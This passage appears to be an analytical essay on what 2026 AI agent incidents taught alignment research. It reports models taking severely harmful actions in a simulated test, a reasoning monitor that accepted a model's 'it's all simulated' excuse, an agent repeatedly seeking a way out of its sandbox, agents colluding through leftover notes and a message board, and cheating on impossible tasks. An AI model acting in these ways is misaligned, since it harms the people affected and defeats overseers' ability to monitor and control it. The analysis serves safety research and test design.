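In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote first that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test, so their rate on real systems may be higher or lower than 30%.

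Oversight also gave mixed results. Anthropic's real-time monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught these kinds of behaviour. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards caught the other cases but would have missed Mythos 5, because it, like the model, accepted the argument that everything was simulated. Researchers had long planned to use one AI system to supervise another, but they needed to observe a capable agent with a plausible excuse to learn that the supervisor might accept it.

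### What people could learn only from agents

Researchers could not have learned some of these lessons in 2023, because agents then gave up too easily. OpenAI noticed that its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but the long-running model it had to withdraw from staff use often kept looking for a way out. A researcher in 2023 could have predicted this behaviour but would have struggled to produce it in a laboratory. This supports Christiano's view that a day of research is worth more when powerful systems exist to study.

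Earlier alignment research prepared people least for coordination between agents. OpenAI found that agents in training discovered one another through notes, some of which they had first written as reminders to themselves or to test how a shared system worked. In the hacking test, an agent was more likely to join the message board if its task was harder or if it spent longer reasoning. An evaluation with one agent, an easy task and a short time limit would not have revealed this behavior.

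Theorists had already warned about the danger of groups of AI systems, but people learned only from the agents of 2026 that leftover notes could be enough to start such a group.

Several of the new remedies involve test design and computer security and have little to do with alignment research. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each task has a solution, since impossible tasks encourage cheating. It also wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone accidentally leaves the connection open, the first sentence still applies, but the second becomes false and may lead the agent to doubt that anything it sees is real. People learned these lessons by running agents and seeing what went wrong.

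On this evidence, "misguided" is too harsh a word for the alignment research of 2023. It identified the main motive behind the largest attack and supplied several of the methods researchers used to investigate it, but it neglected groups of agents and the conditions in which people run them. Suppose a fifth of the research was misdirected, rather than half as in the earlier example. A present day is then worth 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88 of its full value, and the gain from speeding up agents by one day falls from 0.3 to 0.5 × 2 − 0.88 = 0.12 of a day. For the programme that speeds up AI by 30 days, the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe falls from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The fifth is only a guess, but the footnote's argument for haste weakens as the misdirected share gets smaller.

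The share could also be larger, because the companies investigated failures that had already happened, using methods designed to find familiar kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. These investigations also could not have detected a slow loss of control through competition between companies, because that can happen without any agent misbehaving during a test.
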